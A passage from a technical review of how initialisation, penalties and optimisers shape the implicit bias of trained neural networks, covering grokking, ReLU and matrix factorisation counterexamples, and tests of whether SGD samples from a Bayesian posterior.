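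Lyu and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on addition modulo 97, using 40% of all possible sums as training data. The network fitted the training sums within a million steps, while its accuracy on the remaining sums stayed close to chance. After about ten times as many steps, that accuracy jumped to 100%, a pattern known as grokking. Larger initial weights delayed the jump and a larger penalty brought it forward, until the penalty became strong enough to prevent the network from fitting at all. The later solution can also be worse than the early one. On a classification problem they constructed to suit the kernel solution, test accuracy began at 100% and later dropped sharply.

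Finite steps shrink the effective start too, through the same effect that makes SGD balance the two factors of a product. Gradient flow would keep u·v at α², but each step of size η multiplies it by 1 − 4η²g². Larger steps and continuing batch noise therefore push the diagonal network towards the rich regime, as a penalty does. Unlike a penalty, they shrink some pairs more than others, because g depends on the inputs. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2021) reports that SGD reached solutions with a lower validation loss than gradient descent did from the same start, across a range of values of α. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) points out that earlier theory mostly assumed full batches and often infinitely small steps. The formula for Q is exact only under both conditions.

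### How much of the start survives in a trained network

One can't usually compute a deep network's effective start, but one can vary its actual start and see whether the outcome changes. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, did this with ResNets, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR10. They drew the starting weights from a normal distribution and multiplied its standard scale by a factor σ between 0.1 and 2.5. For each training procedure, they averaged the test accuracy over random seeds at every σ, and they call the difference between the highest and lowest averages the procedure's initialisation memory.

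The main experiment trained a nine-layer network for 300 passes through the data. It covered 25 values of σ, five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten seeds, 6,250 models in all. The learning rate (the step size) began at 0.001 and gradually fell, and the SGD runs had no penalty. From each run Das and colleagues kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out validation images. For batches of 128 images, the spreads in percentage points were:

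| Optimiser | Spread in test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD | 26.5 |
| Adam | 4.3 |
| AdamW | 4.7 |
| Muon | 4.0 |

With SGD, average test accuracy fell from 85.0% at σ = 0.1 to 58.6% at σ = 2.5. Training accuracy was above 99.5% at every scale, so fitting the data did not remove the effect of the starting point. AdamW and Muon used a little weight decay, but Adam used none and had a similar spread, so weight decay does not explain why these three optimisers differed from SGD.

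The starting point also affected SGD much more than Adam when accuracy was measured after all 300 passes. On the validation images, SGD scored 85.6% from the smallest start and 61.2% from the largest, while Adam scored 88.5% and 86.3%. Comparing only the versions with the lowest validation loss could have distorted the results, because Adam sometimes reached its lowest loss before it had fitted the training data.

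Longer training did not help SGD. After 5,000 passes at a constant learning rate, the spread was still about 26 points. This check used one seed and five values of σ, but the spread is far larger than the usual variation between seeds, which was mostly below one point. Raising the learning rate to 0.01 and adding a squared penalty of 0.01 together reduced the spread to 0.3 points. Das and colleagues also tested a standard recipe for this kind of network, with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, a small penalty and data augmentation. They compared only the smallest and largest starting scales, and both reached 94.2%. The same recipe with batches of 16 was unstable, and some runs never fully recovered from a bad first pass.

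These networks use batch normalisation, which complicates the interpretation of the spread. It rescales the signals after a layer, so multiplying that layer's weights by a constant c leaves the rescaled output almost unchanged but divides the gradient by c. An SGD step is then c² times smaller relative to the size of the weights. Going from σ = 0.1 to σ = 2.5 therefore slows such a layer at first by a factor of 625 under SGD, but only about 25 under Adam, which largely cancels the change in the gradient. So part of SGD's spread may come from an interaction between the start and the search, in which a larger initial scale reduces the effective step size, rather than from the place where training begins.

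The measure also covers only the overall scale of the initial weights, not the relative scale of the layers or the shape of the distribution. It compares accuracies rather than functions, so networks with a spread of zero can still make different mistakes. In networks of 56 and 110 layers, the SGD spreads were 24.2 and 20.4 points, but many of these networks did not fit their training data when started from large initial scales, so their spreads partly measure failed training. Das and colleagues did not test other data sets or language models. Within these limits, the results show that whether the distribution over random starting networks affects the trained ones depends on the rest of the procedure.

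### Three forgetting clocks

To explain why 5,000 passes changed so little, Das and colleagues propose that one should measure training time by how much of some effect has accumulated, not by passes through the data. They give three such clocks, where η is the learning rate at each step, B the batch size, λ the penalty and Σ a sum over all steps:

- for batch noise in SGD, (1/B)·Σ η²;
- for a squared penalty, λ·Σ η;
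- for adaptive optimisers such as Adam, Σ η.

The clocks come from a model that multiplies its input by a·b. Gradient flow keeps the difference a² − b² constant, and SGD changes it only in proportion to η², so the difference serves as a record of the starting point. The part of the SGD change due to batch noise is proportional to 1/B, which gives the first clock. A penalty multiplies the difference by e^(−2λt), which gives the second. An adaptive optimiser multiplies the gradients of a and b by different factors, so the terms proportional to η, which cancel in SGD, generally remain.

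For SGD with batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.001, the noise clock is at about 0.0007 after 300 passes and 0.012 after 5,000, if we ignore the gradual fall in the learning rate. Both values are tiny, which fits the lack of improvement. With batches of 16 and a learning rate of 0.01, the noise clock is at 4.7, and the spread was 9.7 points.

The penalty clock can be checked against the runs that combined different learning rates and penalties. The table gives the spreads for SGD with batches of 128.

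| Learning rate | No penalty | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.005 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 26.5 | 23.8 | 21.1 | 18.5 |
| 0.01 | 23.8 | 17.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

A learning rate of 0.001 with λ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.01 with λ = 0.001 both give a clock reading of 0.94, and their spreads are close, at 18.5 and 17.4. At a reading of 4.7, the spread is 0.9. The similar spreads at 0.94 are good evidence for the clock, though most of these results come from one seed.

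The clocks are less reliable as a theory of individual steps. They give the size of the changes to a² − b² but not always their direction, and a² − b² does not measure test accuracy. In the a·b model, Adam on the full data set moved a² − b² from −35 to only about −27, because the gradient vanished once the model fitted its target. With noisy batches, a² − b² went to zero. Das and colleagues present the clocks as a way to organise their experiments, not as a theorem about deep networks.

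### Why the contributions do not add

The last table shows why we can't say in general how much of a network's inductive bias comes from the starting point, how much from the penalty and how much from the search. The spread is initially 26.5 points. The penalty of 0.01 alone reduces it by 8.0 points, and the higher learning rate alone reduces it by 2.7. If these effects added up, using both would leave a spread of 15.8 points, but it leaves 0.3. The penalty seems to account for 23.5 points if we add it after raising the learning rate, but 8.0 if we add it before.

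With batches of 16, the same two changes overlap instead of reinforcing each other. The penalty alone removes 20.0 points of spread and the higher learning rate alone removes 13.1, which together exceed the initial spread of 22.8. Each pass has eight times as many steps, so the penalty clock already reaches 7.5 at the lower learning rate, and little of the starting point's effect remains for the higher rate to remove.

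The two-weight example has the same structure. The starting point contributes 1.6·e^(−λT) to the prediction for (1, 0), where 1.6 comes from the starting weights, λ is the penalty strength and T is the training time. The penalty has nothing to remove if the starting weights contribute nothing, and training time doesn't change their contribution if the penalty is zero.

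## Whether the joint preference can be written as one function

In the linear and diagonal models described so far, a single formula ranks the exact fits, and training ends at the one with the lowest value. Many researchers have hoped that this holds more widely. That would mean that for a given architecture, optimiser and starting point, there is a function R of the weights such that whenever training reaches an exact fit, no other exact fit has a lower R. The same R has to work for every data set. For gradient descent from zero on a linear model, R is the length of the weight vector. For the diagonal network, R is the function Q that Woodworth and colleagues derived.

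A learner with such an R chooses as if it were picking the peak of a posterior, under a prior whose density falls as R rises. A constant R meets the definition for any learner, because all exact fits then tie for the lowest value. The hope is therefore meaningful only if R is not constant.

### A single ReLU neuron

Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, tested the hope on one of the smallest nonlinear models, a single ReLU unit with three weights. Its prediction is w·x when that is positive and zero otherwise. They gave it three training examples:

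| Input | Target |
|---|---|
| (3, −1, 0) | 16 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 18 |
| (0, γ, γ) | 0 |

The positive number γ sets the size of the third input. The first two targets are positive, so an exact fit requires 3·w1 − w2 = 16 and 4·w1 + 2·w2 = 18, which gives w1 = 5 and w2 = −1. The third target is zero, so an exact fit also requires γ(w2 + w3) ≤ 0. Since γ is positive and w2 = −1, this means w3 ≤ 1. The exact fits are therefore the points (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 1, whatever γ is, and the shortest of them has s = 0.

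Yet gradient flow from zero ends at a different exact fit for each γ. Vardi and Shamir proved these bounds on the third weight:

| γ | Third weight after training | Prediction for the new input (0, 0, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | between −0.045 and −0.035 | about 0.04 |
| 2 | between −0.12 and −0.10 | about 0.11 |
| 5 | between −0.22 and −0.20 | about 0.21 |

The third weight moves because the second weight rises early in training, before falling to its final value of −1. It rises because the first two examples initially push the weights in the direction (6, 1, 0). While w2 + w3 is positive, the unit's prediction for the third example is too high, and training lowers w3 at the rate γ²(w2 + w3). Later the first two examples pull w2 down. Once w2 + w3 reaches zero, the unit's output on the third example stays at zero, so w3 stops changing. A larger γ pushes w3 down more strongly before then.

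These three data sets have the same exact fits, so an R that doesn't depend on the data must rank those fits the same way for all three. The three end points must therefore tie. (For the same reason, the neuron lacks the fixed-odds property.) Vardi and Shamir show that these ties spread. Rotating all the inputs rotates the end point, and doubling the targets doubles it, so a tie at one place implies ties in every direction and at every scale.

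Their proof compares γ = 1 with γ = 0, for which training ends at (5, −1, 0). It follows that R stays the same when any non-zero weight vector is changed by a perpendicular step of about 0.8% of its length. Two nearby vectors of equal length can reach a common point in this way, so R can depend only on length. Each step also makes the vector about 0.003% longer, so repeated steps lead from any length to arbitrarily large ones with the same R. R also has this value at the lengths in between, because it never decreases along a perpendicular step of any size. R is therefore constant everywhere except possibly at zero.

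This conclusion also holds for preferences over functions, because any two different non-zero weight vectors compute different functions here. The conclusion requires the flat part of the ReLU. Vardi and Shamir show that if the activation always rises with its input, gradient flow ends at the exact fit nearest its starting point, as in a linear model.

Length still works as an approximation. For any nondecreasing activation, including the ReLU, they prove that if gradient flow reaches an exact fit, it ends at most twice as far from the start as the nearest exact fit is. Training never increases the distance to any exact fit, so the end point is no farther from the nearest exact fit than the start was. The triangle inequality then gives the factor of two.

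In the example the approximation is far better than that, since the end point for γ = 5 is less than 0.1% longer than the shortest exact fit. The guarantee alone, however, allows any third weight from about −8.8 to 1, so the prediction for (0, 0, −1) could be anything from 0 to 8.8. Such a bound can help prove that a trained model will predict well on average, but it doesn't determine which function training returns.

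Vardi and Shamir then multiply the unit's output by a second trainable weight v, which gives the smallest two-layer ReLU network. Gradient flow keeps ‖w‖² − v² constant, so training from very small initial weights ends with ‖w‖ and v almost equal. R may favour such balanced weights over unbalanced ones, but among balanced weights it must again be constant away from zero. Balance has no effect on predictions in this network, because every function it can compute with a positive v can also be computed with balanced weights.

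This second result assumes that, for γ = 5, the third component of v·w tends to a negative value as the initialization shrinks. Vardi and Shamir support this with simulations of gradient descent from starting values of v between 1 and 0.00001. Every run reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁵, and the third component appeared to settle below zero. If the assumption holds, no R for two-layer ReLU networks in general can be a preference for small norms or sparse weights, because it would have to apply to this network too. Both results concern the squared loss and all possible data sets, so an R might still exist for a narrower class of problems.

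### Letting R depend on the data

Since the three data sets differ only in γ, one could let R depend on the data. Without a restriction on that dependence, a suitable R exists for every learner and explains nothing. As Vardi and Shamir note, one can define R as 0 for the weights that training returns on the given data set and 1 for all others. This R explains as little as a prior that puts all its probability on the function that a single run returned.

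Letting R depend on the inputs but not on the targets doesn't help. For fixed inputs, each setting of the weights exactly fits only one list of targets, its own predictions. So R can be set to 0 if training on those predictions would return the same weights, and to 1 otherwise. This R does not depend on the actual targets, yet it matches any deterministic learner that reaches exact fits, though evaluating it requires running the training.

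A useful restriction must therefore limit the form of R. For example, the penalty that matches early stopping in linear regression is always quadratic, and one can calculate its coefficients from the training time and the spread of the inputs. The step-size penalty, (η/4)·‖∇L‖², also depends on the data, but only through the slope of the loss. Both formulas give testable predictions about new data sets. Vardi and Shamir suggest looking for an R that depends on the data in some simple way, or one that holds approximately.

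### Convex problems that defeat any fixed regulariser

Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020), in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, looked for a different kind of limit by studying SGD on convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum. Their test is more lenient than requiring SGD to minimise R exactly, because a regulariser R fails only if some other weights have a strictly lower R and a training loss no higher than SGD's.

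Their basic example has two weights and a loss that is zero on the half-line of points (a, 1) with a ≥ 0. Elsewhere the loss is half the smallest value of d1² + d1·d2 + d2², where (d1, d2) is the difference between the weights and a point on the half-line. From (0, 0), the downhill direction is (1, 2), so training moves to the right as well as up. With very small steps it ends at about (0.19, 1), although (0, 1) is closer to the start. If the loss is instead the ordinary squared distance to the whole line of points (a, 1), training ends at (0, 1).

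Both points have zero loss on both problems, so R must have the same value at both. Suppose R is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, as the squared length does. Then some point between the two has a lower R, and that point also has zero loss on both problems. So no strongly convex R describes SGD on all convex problems.

Dauber and colleagues extend the result to a much larger class of functions R by rotating and adjusting this construction. They require only that R is not constant away from zero, and that if it penalises some weights it also penalises those very close by. The second condition excludes artificial functions that penalise only scattered points which SGD never reaches. For every such R, there is a convex problem on which SGD's answer has a higher R than another answer whose loss is no higher. The size of the gap in R depends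 on which R is chosen.

They also consider regularisers that may depend on the distribution that generates the examples, but not on the particular sample. If the number of weights is more than a tenth of the number of examples, there is a distribution for which any strongly convex R fails on at least about one sample in ten. In the construction, each example pushes one pair of weights in one of two directions at random, and the loss afterwards is the same either way. SGD's end point therefore depends on which examples it drew. A preference fixed for the whole distribution can't favour all these end points at once.

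For regularisers that are not strongly convex, the conclusion is weaker. Some R may correctly describe where SGD ends up, for instance by allowing every point inside a ball. But Dauber and colleagues construct a distribution for which, with probability at least one tenth, a very large set of weights does as well as SGD's on both the loss and R. This set is large enough that a learner choosing arbitrarily from it could overfit on some convex problem. SGD provably predicts well in their setting, so R alone does not explain its success. They accept that some implicit bias always exists and dispute only that identifying it is enough to explain generalisation.

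They leave open whether a strongly convex R could work when there are far fewer weights than examples. Their partial answer uses two weights and individual losses that are not convex, although the average loss is.

These constructions may tell us little about neural networks. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, describe the objectives as carefully crafted. They argue that we shouldn't expect one preference to hold across all objectives, because implicit regularisation comes from the combination of an optimiser and a model. This seems right. Dauber and colleagues build a loss to defeat a given R, but a particular architecture can produce only some losses, and that one may not be among them. Their theorems therefore don't rule out an R for a particular architecture. Vardi and Shamir's theorem does rule one out for the single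 ReLU unit, using ordinary training examples.

### The matrix factorisation dispute

Much of the debate over R has been about matrix completion, in which a learner sees some entries of a matrix and predicts the rest. Each visible entry is a training example, and each hidden one is a test input. In matrix factorisation, the prediction is the product of two weight matrices, which makes the model a two-layer network without an activation function. The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, and its nuclear norm is their sum.

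Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, trained this model to recover symmetric 50 × 50 matrices, which have 1,275 independent entries. In one experiment, the true matrix had rank 2, and they gave the model 300 random measurements of it. Nothing limited the rank of the model. Gradient descent with small steps and a start close to zero still recovered the matrix well, and the solutions had nearly the smallest nuclear norm of any exact fit. The preference for a low nuclear norm persisted with far too few measurements to recover the matrix. They conjectured that R is exactly the nuclear norm in the limit as the start and the step size shrink to zero.

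They proved this for measurements whose matrices commute, meaning that AB = BA for any two of the matrices A and B. In that case the model's state depends only on the total error on each example, not on the order in which the errors occurred. If the matrices are diagonal, the theorem reduces to the preference for a small sum of absolute values in diagonal networks with small initial weights. When the matrices do not commute, the order matters. Even with two measurements, a suitable sequence of errors could in general bring the model close to any matrix of the permitted kind. A proof for this case would therefore have to use the particular errors that training produces.

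Sanjeev Arora and colleagues extended the commuting theorem to any number of layers in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019), but they doubted the general conjecture. They showed that gradient descent from small initial weights makes large singular values grow faster and small ones grow more slowly, and that this effect gets stronger with depth. The nuclear norm doesn't depend on depth, so it can't account for the difference between depths. They conjectured instead that for any norm there are observations on which training fails to minimise it.

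Razin and Cohen proved a stronger statement with a 2 × 2 matrix. The learner is given the two off-diagonal entries, both 1, and the bottom-right entry, 0, and must predict the top-left entry, x. The singular values of every exact fit multiply to 1 and add up to √(x² + 4). The nuclear norm is their sum, so it is smallest at x = 0, where both singular values are 1. At x = 10 they are about 10.1 and 0.1, so the matrix is close to rank 1. Minimising any norm keeps x bounded, but the matrix approaches rank 1 only as |x| grows without limit.

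Which of these happens depends on the initialisation. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc, and Razin and Cohen show that its sign never changes during gradient flow. If the determinant starts positive, ad stays greater than bc. As training fits the data, bc approaches 1 and d approaches 0, so a has to grow to infinity. Under common random initialisations, the determinant starts positive with probability one half, regardless of how small the initial weights are.

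When training starts from a small multiple of the identity matrix, which has a positive determinant, the loss goes to zero and x grows without limit. When it starts from the same small multiple of the matrix with 0s on the diagonal and 1s off it, x stays at 0 and training ends at the solution with the smallest nuclear norm.

The example does not require the bottom-right entry to be exactly zero. If that entry is 0.01 and the determinant starts positive, any exact fit that training reaches has x of at least 100, whereas the nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0.01. Razin and Cohen suggest that rank describes the preference better than any norm. Vardi and Shamir point out that Razin and Cohen's result excludes norms, while their own excludes every R and holds even when training converges to finite weights.

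Because the weights diverge in the zero case, that example does not formally refute the 2017 conjecture, which assumed that training converges to an exact fit. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, gave a counterexample that does. In a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix, the learner sees a 1 in row 1, column 3, and a 100 both in row 1, column 4, and in row 2, column 3. (The mirror-image entries are visible too.) Two of the exact fits are:

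| Exact fit | Rank | Nuclear norm | Entry in row 2, column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest nuclear norm | 2 | 400 | 1 |
| Reached by gradient flow from a tiny start | 1 | 20,002 | 10,000 |

Training favors the lower-rank fit even though its nuclear norm is 50 times as large, and the two fits predict very different values for the hidden entry.

Li and colleagues argue that gradient flow from a tiny start is equivalent to a procedure that they call greedy low-rank learning:

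1. Start with the zero matrix and find the rank-one matrix whose addition lowers the loss fastest.
2. Add a tiny amount of it and train with the rank limited to one until progress stops.
3. If the loss is still not as low as possible, find the best new rank-one addition given the remaining errors, raise the limit by one and train all the factors again.
4. Repeat until the loss can't fall any further.

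The reason is that small components grow exponentially at different rates. Suppose every entry of the matrix is visible, its eigenvalues are 2 and 1, and both components start at size α. The component with eigenvalue μ stays close to zero until about time ln(1/α)/(2μ), then rises quickly to its final value. For α = 0.000001, these times are 3.5 and 6.9. At time 5 the components are at 1.99 and 0.02, so the model is almost exactly rank 1. When some entries are hidden, a low-rank model may already fit all the visible ones, and training then ends without learning another component.

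The equivalence requires one addition to be strictly the best at each stage, along with some technical conditions. It also applies in the limit of infinitely small initialization, though Li and colleagues show that models with three or more layers come close to this limit from much larger initializations. The procedure is a heuristic for finding a low rank, so it may not find the lowest. Rank alone also wouldn't fully define R, since many exact fits can have the same rank.

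*Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (2024) lists results on both sides of the dispute. Some support a preference for low nuclear norm in the commuting case, and others for low rank in various settings with small initial weights. These results are compatible because the commuting case is a special case in which the order of events doesn't matter.

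### Estimating a penalty from the gradients

Rudoler and colleagues avoid the question of whether an exact R exists. They choose, from a family of penalties, the one whose slope best cancels the loss's remaining slope at the end of training. This is a regression with one equation for each weight. If the penalty is a weighted sum of known terms, such as the squared and the absolute weights, least squares gives the coefficients.

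They judge a fitted penalty in two ways. The first is the share of the loss gradient's squared length that the penalty accounts for, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a penalty that does no better than having no penalty. The second is the retraining test, which replaces the component under study with the estimated penalty. The ridge penalty for dropout failed this test.

The two-weight example shows why both checks are necessary. The lasso solution for λ = 1 is (0, 2.25), where the downhill slope of the loss is (0.5, 1). The ridge penalty that best fits this slope has λ = 0.44 and accounts for 80% of the squared gradient. However, training with this ridge penalty leads to (0.92, 1.84), so the prediction for (1, 0) is 0.92 instead of 0. Rudoler and colleagues also warn that a close match of gradients doesn't establish that the penalty would reproduce the original model.

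In deep ReLU networks they trained with known mixtures of squared and absolute penalties, the method recovered the strengths accurately in the middle of the range. It was less accurate for very weak penalties, which left too little trace, and for very strong ones, which pushed many weights close to zero, where the smoothed absolute penalty looks like a squared one. They also recovered the step-size penalty by estimating its coefficient from the difference between the steps of gradient descent and the path of gradient flow.

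The main obstacle is identifiability. A general quadratic penalty on ten weights has 55 coefficients, but one run gives only ten equations, so recovering the full early-stopping penalty took several data sets. If two candidate penalties have nearly parallel gradients at the trained weights, the method can't separate their contributions.

A more basic limit is that the method can't explain the choice among exact fits, because the slope of the loss is zero at an exact fit, which leaves the regression nothing to explain. Applied to the two-weight model after training from (0, 0) to (1, 2), it would return a ridge penalty of zero, even though training picked out one point on a line of exact fits. Examining the individual steps wouldn't help, because plain gradient descent moves exactly along the slope of the loss. The method can estimate what a removable component such as early stopping adds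 to training, but it can't supply the R that Vardi and Shamir ruled out.

### Closed forms, stages and random seeds

If a non-constant R exists, the learner's bias has a closed form. Given two solutions that fit the data, one can compute from the solutions alone which one training favors. Otherwise, one has to follow the bias stage by stage, with one rule predicting what the model learns first from a given data set, another predicting what it learns next given what it already has, and so on until training ends. Each stage depends on the one before, so one can't make the final comparison without working through them all.

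Greedy low-rank learning is a bias of this second kind, since the best second component depends on the errors that remain after the first. The ReLU neuron is another example, because predicting its third weight requires working out when the third example stops having an effect. In the commuting case of matrix factorisation, by contrast, only the accumulated errors matter, and a closed form exists. A bias without a known closed form can still be simple and predictable. The greedy procedure, for example, takes four steps to describe and applies to any smooth convex loss on the matrix.

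The matrix models show that variation between random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, can occur without much need for a stage-by-stage description, and vice versa. Seed variation is nevertheless often taken as a sign of path dependence, which means that the trained model is sensitive to details of the route that training took. Li and colleagues trained on 30% of the entries of a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3, with 20 seeds at each initial scale. As the scale shrank, the runs converged to the path of the greedy procedure, so a tiny random start has almost no influence on the result, although the result has to be worked out in stages. In Razin and Cohen's 2 × 2 problem, the seed determines the sign of the determinant however small the initial scale is, and that sign determines whether the hidden entry must diverge.

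Accuracy is a poor measure of how much deep networks vary between seeds. Das and colleagues' image classifiers differed little in accuracy from seed to seed, but they may not have computed nearly the same function. In the 2 × 2 problem, runs that fit the visible entries equally well can differ by any amount on the hidden one. A better test would compare predictions across seeds on inputs where exact fits are known to differ.

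Path dependence also affects how much one can learn from a partly trained model. The sign of the determinant never changes, and the ReLU neuron's third weight stays fixed once the unit switches off for the third example, so inspecting either model early can reveal a property it will keep. In the networks that Lyu and colleagues used to study grokking, the late solution replaced the early one, so inspecting a network halfway through training would have led to the wrong conclusion about its final solution.

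Results that vary between seeds can still be consistent with a prior. Suppose we train the two-weight model many times from starting weights drawn from independent standard normal distributions. All runs predict 5 for the training input, but their predictions for (1, 0) are spread around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.89. Each run ends at the exact fit nearest its start, so the end points follow a normal distribution along the line of exact fits, centred on (1, 2). This is exactly the posterior of a Bayesian who assumes that the target contains no error and whose prior, fixed before the data arrive, is the distribution of starting weights.

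## Whether trained networks behave like samples from a Bayesian posterior

Several researchers have proposed that neural networks in general behave roughly like the two-weight model with random starting weights, whose training results are samples from a posterior. If they are right, one can find a network's prior without analysing the optimiser, by drawing weights at random from the starting distribution and measuring how often the network computes each function.

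### Random networks as a prior

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, state this proposal in terms of the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of the weights to the function that the network computes with it. The prior P(f) is the probability that random weights map to f. For a training set S without label errors, the posterior probability of any function f that fits S is

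P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. Drawing random weights until a draw fits S returns each of these functions with exactly this probability.

P_SGD(f | S) is the probability that SGD, starting from random weights and stopping once the network fits S, ends at f. The proposal is that P_SGD(f | S) is close to P_B(f | S). If this is right, trained networks approximately share the posterior's fixed-odds property, and P(f) summarises their inductive bias.

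A perceptron with two inputs shows that the distribution of trained networks can differ from the Bayesian posterior. It returns 1 when w1·x1 + w2·x2 is positive, so the weights that compute a given function form a wedge in the (w1, w2) plane. OR needs two positive weights, so its wedge is a quarter of the plane. "Copy the second input" needs a positive w2 and a negative w1 of smaller size, so its wedge is an eighth. Suppose the starting weights are independent standard normals, the only training example is 01→1, and training takes very small steps. Training then changes only w2, because the first input is zero.

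| Function | Untrained | Posterior | Trained until it fits | Trained indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Copy the second input | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Second input and not the first | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 |
| All others | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If w2 starts below zero, training raises it until it is just positive and then stops. The label for the input 11 then depends on the sign of w1, which is why "second input and not the first" gains probability. With the logistic loss and no stopping rule, w2 eventually outgrows w1, and the network no longer ends up at that function. The odds of OR to "copy the second input" are 2 to 1 before training and in the posterior, but 4 to 1 in the fourth column and 1 to 1 in the last. The random-network prior therefore does not describe even this tiny learner, and experiments are needed to tell whether it describes larger ones.

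### Comparing the two distributions

Mingard and colleagues estimated both distributions for several networks, each of which sorted inputs into two classes:

| Data | Training examples | Test inputs | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: odd or even handwritten digits | 10,000 | 100 | Fully connected, two hidden layers of 1,024 units |
| Fashion-MNIST: two groups of clothing | 10,000 | 100 | Fully connected and convolutional |
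| IMDb: positive or negative film reviews | 45,000 | 50 | LSTM, which processes a text word by word |
| Ionosphere: 34 measurements per example | 301 | 50 | Fully connected, three hidden layers of 256 units |

They defined each function by the labels it gives to the test inputs, so with 100 test images there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions. To estimate P_SGD, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random starts, stopped each one after the first pass with no training errors, and counted how often each function appeared.

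Mingard and colleagues estimated P_B for these data with a Gaussian process rather than by guessing weights, because a random network almost never fits 10,000 labels. Each output of a very wide random network is a sum over many hidden units, so by the central limit theorem the network's outputs on any finite set of inputs approach a joint normal distribution. One can calculate the covariances from the architecture, and standard formulas then give the distribution of the test outputs given the training outputs.

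For the squared loss, they conditioned this process on targets of +1 and −1, drew test outputs and kept only the signs. The result differs slightly from the posterior defined above, because this conditioning also constrains the size of the training outputs. For the cross-entropy loss, which is the logistic loss when there are two classes, they needed a further approximation and calculated P_B only for functions that the optimiser had found.

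The agreement was closest for the squared loss on MNIST, with a million samples from each distribution. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The two sets of samples shared 913 functions, which held 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's. In each distribution, a few tens of functions held 90% of the probability. For these functions the two probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten, although the average function had a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The two probabilities were also correlated on the other data sets and with optimisers such as Adam, though less tightly in some cases.

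This is better evidence than a prior chosen to match a single run, because the prior came from the architecture and not from the trained networks. But the agreement is less surprising than the number of possible functions, about 10³⁰, makes it look. Any method with an error near 2% must concentrate on functions with few mistakes, and only about 167,000 labellings of 100 images contain three mistakes or fewer. Mingard and colleagues also found that mistakes on different images were roughly independent, so a function's probability is roughly the product of the probabilities of its labels on the individual images. Agreement over functions then mostly requires agreement about how hard each of the 100 images is.

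The agreement also doesn't establish the fixed-odds property. Two probabilities that are each accurate to within a factor of ten can give odds that are wrong by a factor of nearly a hundred. The experiments also mainly used one training set per task, and Mingard and colleagues leave averaging over training sets to future work. A direct test would compare the odds between the same two functions across overlapping training sets. It would have to record the functions' labels on all the inputs involved, because the odds between labelings of a test set alone can shift even if the learner is perfectly Bayesian. In the OR and XOR example, the odds that the input 11 has the label 1 rise from 1.3 to 5 when such a learner sees the third example.

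### Where the agreement weakens

Trained networks most clearly failed to match the posterior when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the MNIST training labels. The average test error rose to 13.4% for the trained networks, but only to 5.8% for the Gaussian process. The functions found by both training and posterior sampling held 99.3% of the posterior probability but only 24.3% of the probability for trained networks. Training therefore found the functions that the posterior favours, but most runs ended at functions that never appeared in the posterior sample.

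Mingard and colleagues explain this by comparing two regions of weight space. The first contains the weights that compute a function, and its size determines P_B. The second is the function's basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training ends at that function, and its size determines P_SGD. If the first region varies in size by many orders of magnitude between functions, the second probably varies with it, even if the optimiser has its own bias. For example, a tenfold change in the odds between two functions hardly matters when the prior odds are 10²⁰ to 1, but it can reverse their order when the prior odds are 3 to 1. Random labels flatten the posterior, so the optimiser's bias matters more. This argument is a heuristic, and Mingard and colleagues do not expect it to hold for an arbitrary learner.

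Test error also varied with batch size. With Adam and the cross-entropy loss on MNIST, it averaged 1.13% for batches of 32, 2.20% for 128 and 2.67% for 512. The posterior does not depend on the batch size, so it cannot match all three results. Quadrupling the learning rate for batches of 512 reduced the error to 2.14% and made the most probable functions resemble those for batches of 128. With the squared loss, larger batches improved accuracy instead.

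The neural tangent kernel, a theoretical model of gradient descent in an infinitely wide network trained with infinitely small steps, also differed from the posterior. Its average error on MNIST was 1.69%, between those of SGD and the posterior, but the functions it found accounted for only 65.8% of SGD's probability and 77.5% of the posterior's. So three methods with nearly the same accuracy can distribute their probability differently across functions.

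Mingard and colleagues distinguish the question of why large networks generalise at all from the question of how to improve a network that already generalises. They attribute generalisation itself mainly to the prior and argue that the optimiser makes only smaller corrections. The random-label result limits this conclusion to tasks where the prior strongly favours a few of the functions that fit the training data.

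### Changing the prior

If the prior explains why networks generalise, a network with a worse prior should generalise worse. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, tested this on Boolean functions of seven variables. Seven variables give 128 possible inputs and so 2¹²⁸ possible functions. The network had ten layers, with 40 units in each hidden layer, and used the tanh activation function, which limits each unit's output to between −1 and 1.

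They varied the prior through σ_w, the standard deviation of the random weights. A small σ_w puts the network in an ordered regime, where similar inputs usually get similar outputs, and a large σ_w puts it in a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. They sampled 100 million random networks at each setting and measured the complexity K of each function by how well Lempel–Ziv compression shortens its list of 128 outputs.

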